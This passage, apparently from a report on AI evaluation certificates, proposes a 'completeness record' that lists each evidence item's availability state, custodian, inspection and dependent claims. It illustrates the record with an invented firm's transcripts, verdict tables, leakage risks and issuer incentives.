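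Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a figure is wrong. Evaluators have nothing comparable for claims such as "the risk is very low", so they often can't work out how much a missing document could change the conclusion.

### The fields of a completeness record

The best features of these schemes fit together in a completeness record, the part of a certificate that lists its evidence and the claims that depend on it. The version below is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it. It has nine fields:

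| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Evidence item | One kind of record, with the number of files |
| State | One of the six states described below |
| Reason | Why the item isn't fully public, and who asked for that |
| Digest | The fingerprint or commitment, and the method used |
| Custodian | Who holds the item, and how to ask for access |
| Inspected by | Who has examined it, how much of it, and what they did |
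| Expiry date | When the evidence may disappear |
| Dependent claims | The claims that the item could change |
| Verdict for each audience | What each group of readers can conclude |

The state is the field that replaces "partial":

| State | Meaning | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can download the item | Check it |
| Redacted | The issuer has published it with parts removed | Check the rest, and ask about the gaps |
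| Held by a custodian | A named party confirms that it has the item | Ask the custodian, or find a reviewer with access |
| Referenced only | The certificate gives a location and usually a digest, but no outsider has confirmed that the item is there | Ask for it |
| Destroyed | The item existed but nobody can recover it | Look for other evidence |
| Never collected | Nobody made the record | Ask for it in the next test |

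If an item's parts are in different states, each part should have its own row.

If evidence is incomplete, the issuer should choose a reason from a fixed list and add an explanation in its own words, much as California's law makes developers describe their redactions. *EIO-Agents* uses a fixed list of 48 limitations, and its software rejects any entry that isn't on the list. A fixed list makes certificates easier to compare.

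The "Inspected by" field must record how much the inspector saw, because this can change the result. When Naik and colleagues had a new panel of AI judges rate the same material, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, where most of the panels had seen different material, only 11 of 22 levels agreed. The field should also state the inspector's relationship to the issuer, since a developer's check of its own files is worth less than an outsider's.

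Sokolov keeps "expired" separate from "contested" because an item can expire without being false. Conclusions can also go out of date. Naik and colleagues require a new assessment before anyone reuses a result more than twelve months old, and their result lapses when the developer releases a new version. A certificate for version 3.1 of Model X should likewise lapse when version 3.2 replaces it.

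A claim depends on an item if the item could contain something that would change the answer, which is the same test used for sufficiency. The field that records these dependencies takes the most thought to fill in, but it lets a reader ignore gaps that don't matter.

The verdicts are "supported", "contradicted", "inconclusive" and "not checked". "Not checked" applies when an audience has the evidence but hasn't examined it yet, like Hillier's program with the unread signature. Each audience's verdict should be based only on what that audience can check for itself.

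The issuer should keep the results separate but sign all the rows together, along with the certificate they belong to. Hu and colleagues tried moving a claim from one record to another. Keeping the citation and the log as separate documents exposed only 18% of these swaps, and giving both the same run number raised that to 23%. Binding them into one signed-off digest exposed 99%.

### The record for the invented certificate

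Suppose the invented firm publishes 460 transcripts without the customers' names and gives the other 40 to a regulator. The hospital has regraded the 460 and found 9 failures. An auditor has regraded 10 of the 40, chosen at random, and agreed with the judge model every time. The first part of the invented record describes what exists and where it is:

| Evidence item | State | Reason | Digest | Custodian |
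|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. 460 transcripts | Redacted | Privacy: customers' names | Commitments | Firm |
| B. 40 transcripts | Held by a custodian | Misuse: dangerous instructions, at the developer's request | Commitments | Regulator |
| C. 500 pass-or-fail labels | Public | None needed | SHA-256 | Firm |
| D. Rubric and scoring code | Public | None needed | SHA-256 | Firm |
| E. Log of which weights ran | Referenced only | Trade secret | SHA-256 | Developer |
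| F. Log of the firm's trial runs | Destroyed | Routine deletion after 30 days | None | None |
| G. Outside count of all runs | Never collected | Nobody issued numbered tickets | None | None |

The second part covers who has looked at each item, how long it will last and what depends on it. The numbers in the last column refer to the claims in the next table.

| Item | Inspected by | Expiry date | Dependent claims |
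|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital: regraded all 460 | December 2031 | 1, 3, 4 |
| B | Auditor: regraded 10 at random. Regulator: checked all 40 digests | December 2036 | 1, 4 |
| C | Hospital and auditor: counted all 500 | December 2031 | 2, 4 |
| D | Hospital and auditor: used both in regrading | December 2031 | 3, 4 |
| E | Nobody | Unknown | 5 |
| F | Nobody | Already gone | 6 |
| G | Nobody | Not applicable | 6 |

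The verdicts then follow:

| Claim | Hospital | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All 500 transcripts match their digests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Supported |
| 2. The judge model marked 12 conversations as failures | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 3. The tested model failed in fewer than 10% of the 500 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 4. The tested model failed in fewer than 5% | Inconclusive | Supported, with 95% confidence | Not checked |
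| 5. The tested model was version 3.1 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 6. The firm held no other test conversations | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Item B isn't listed under claim 3 because even 40 failures would leave the rate below 10%. Claim 4 has a different verdict for each audience. The hospital's worst case is 9.8%, while the auditor's clean sample puts the upper limit at 4.2%. The regulator has all 40 transcripts but hasn't graded them. The hospital could also accept the auditor's verdict on trust.

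The hospital can also use the record to decide what to do next. The regulator could settle claim 4 by grading its 40 transcripts, which might take a day. The developer could help with claim 5 by showing the auditor its log. Nothing in the record can help verify claim 6, because one item is gone and the other never existed. The hospital should therefore ask for numbered tickets in the next test.

When an entry changes, the firm should publish a new signed version and keep the old one in a transparency log. Otherwise the firm could quietly change "held by a custodian" to "destroyed".

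### Does the record leak information?

A critic could object that the record reveals some of what the redactions protect. A thief could learn from the invented record that a regulator has 40 transcripts worth stealing. A separate row for each transcript would be worse, because it could show which conversations produced instructions for which weapon.

Abak warns that outsiders may also guess hidden content, such as a redacted name, from its digest, or link records through identifiers that stay the same. Commitments prevent the guessing, but they aren't interchangeable with ordinary digests, so the record has to state which one it uses.

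The firm can reduce these risks by grouping the 40 transcripts in one row, as above, and giving only a general reason. It could describe the custodian publicly as "a national regulator" and give the name to readers who need it. It could also give the regulator a more detailed record and publish a commitment to that record.

The firm can't hide the number 40, because the hospital needs it to calculate the worst case. Revealing it seems worth the risk, since the number alone is of little use to a thief.

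Occasionally the existence of an item is itself secret, for example when the evidence concerns a model the developer hasn't announced. The firm should then state that it has left out at least one row and mark the affected claims "inconclusive". If it can't reveal even that much, it should remove those claims from the certificate.

### Will issuers fill it in favourably?

The more serious objection is that the issuer fills in the record and wants it to look good. The issuer could leave out a row, or write "destroyed" for a file it would rather not show, and a signature doesn't prevent this. In Abak's format, every record includes a signed statement of what it covers and what it doesn't, but Abak accepts that a dishonest producer can lie in that statement.

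*EIO-Agents* partly solves this with a rule that results are "computed, not declared". The software determines from the evidence whether a claim is proven, and rejects a record whose entries contradict each other. To test the checker, the developers plant 31 errors in a valid record, such as a user's message marked as proof of the agent's behaviour, and it has to catch them all. The specification still lacks a second, independent implementation, and it comes from a company that also makes an evaluation tool.

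The same approach would work for much of the completeness record. The hospital's software can download the public files, recompute their digests and derive many of the verdicts. The regulator can sign a receipt for the 40 transcripts, and the auditor can sign its own entry under "inspected by". The issuer then controls only the list of items, the reasons, the dependent claims, and the statements that an item was destroyed or never collected.

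A standard list of rows would make omissions easier to spot. *EIO-Agents* similarly specifies which kinds of evidence a decision about each of the 58 behaviours it covers must cite. For a failure rate, the list might require transcripts, labels, a rubric, a record of the model's identity and a count of all runs. An empty row would make the claims that depend on it inconclusive. Similarly, missing evidence can never raise a level in the scheme by Naik and colleagues.

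This removes the incentive to leave a row blank, but not the incentive to hide unfavorable evidence. If the log of trial runs showed 19 worse campaigns, the firm would still prefer to mark the log "destroyed" and accept an inconclusive verdict than to produce a log that contradicts its claim. The hospital can make this harder by asking for the list of items and their digests before the test begins, so that it can tell if a file later goes missing.

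An honest issuer's certificate with three inconclusive claims looks worse than a rival's that has no completeness record and so shows no gaps. Buyers have to correct for this themselves, as CISA's guidance lets them do with software lists that omit essential data. The hospital could treat a missing row in any certificate it receives as "never collected".
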